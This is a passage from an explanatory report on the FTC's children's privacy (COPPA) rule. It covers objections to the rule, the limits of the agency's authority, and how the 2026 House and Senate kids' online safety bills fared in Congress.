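Ferguson's second objection was to the ban on keeping children's data indefinitely. He wrote that adults might find that a company had erased their childhood diaries and photographs, while a company that promised to delete data after 200 years might technically comply. His third objection was that the FTC had created no exception for age verification. A service may need parental consent before it can check a photograph or an identity document to find out whether a user is a child.

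Most of these changes would loosen the limits on operators, which the coalition wanted to tighten. Ferguson did suggest one extra protection, a notice to every parent whenever an operator changes its third-party service providers. The FTC has since partly addressed his third objection in its 2026 policy statement on age verification, but the statement is a promise about enforcement and does not change the Rule. The agency's planned review could add an exception to the text. The coalition would probably resist one that covered face scans, since in 2024 it opposed any new exception for biometric data, even for security.

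### What only Congress can change

The FTC could revisit several of its refusals without new legislation. It did not say it lacked the power to restrict attribution or contextual advertising, set conditions for school technology, or require itemized notices.

Other gaps come from the statute. Only Congress can extend COPPA to teenagers or to inferences about a child that companies draw from other sources. Such inferences fall outside COPPA because, as the FTC noted, the law regulates information collected from the child. Congress could also remove the provision that protects repeated contact with children, but courts could still strike down a broad ban on prompts under the First Amendment.

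Golin's proposed ban on targeted advertising would clearly need legislation to cover teenagers. For younger children, the Rule allows targeted advertising if a parent opts in. Consumer Reports argued that common kinds of behavioral tracking were already illegal even with a parent's consent, because operators may not demand more data than an activity reasonably requires. A group of scholars disagreed because other parts of the Rule let parents consent to such tracking.

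The FTC had considered defining "activity" to include an entire website or service, which the coalition supported. State attorneys general, often the coalition's allies, thought a definition would make the Rule less adaptable. The agency dropped the idea and said it had never meant to ban behavioral advertising that parents had agreed to. A ban in the statute would settle the matter and also protect children whose parents click "yes" without reading. This fits the coalition's view that notice and consent alone cannot keep children safe online.

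Congress was still divided over the legislation in the summer of 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reported that House negotiators agreed in June on changes to their children's safety bill, including privacy and data broker provisions. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who champions the Kids Online Safety Act in the Senate, called the revised version "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

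The House passed its package anyway on June 29, and Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified the competing Senate measure as an obstacle. Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026) reported a vote of 267 to 117. The package left out a provision senators considered essential, a duty of care that would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to protect minors from harm. Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reported that key senators thought the bill did too little to hold large technology companies accountable.

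On August 5 a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act and sent it to the Senate floor, according to Hagen (2026), *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee advanced four proposals that day, aimed at addictive design and AI chatbots, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless". The two chambers still had to settle their differences, and neither the Kids Online Safety Act nor COPPA 2.0 had yet become law.

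Like COPPA 2.0, the House package includes privacy protections for teenagers. But Congress could protect teenagers' data without banning targeted advertising to them, so passing the package would not necessarily give Golin what he asked for in January 2025. His April 2025 statement supported both the Kids Online Safety Act and COPPA 2.0, but it came more than a year before the House vote and does not show that he supported a version without the duty of care.
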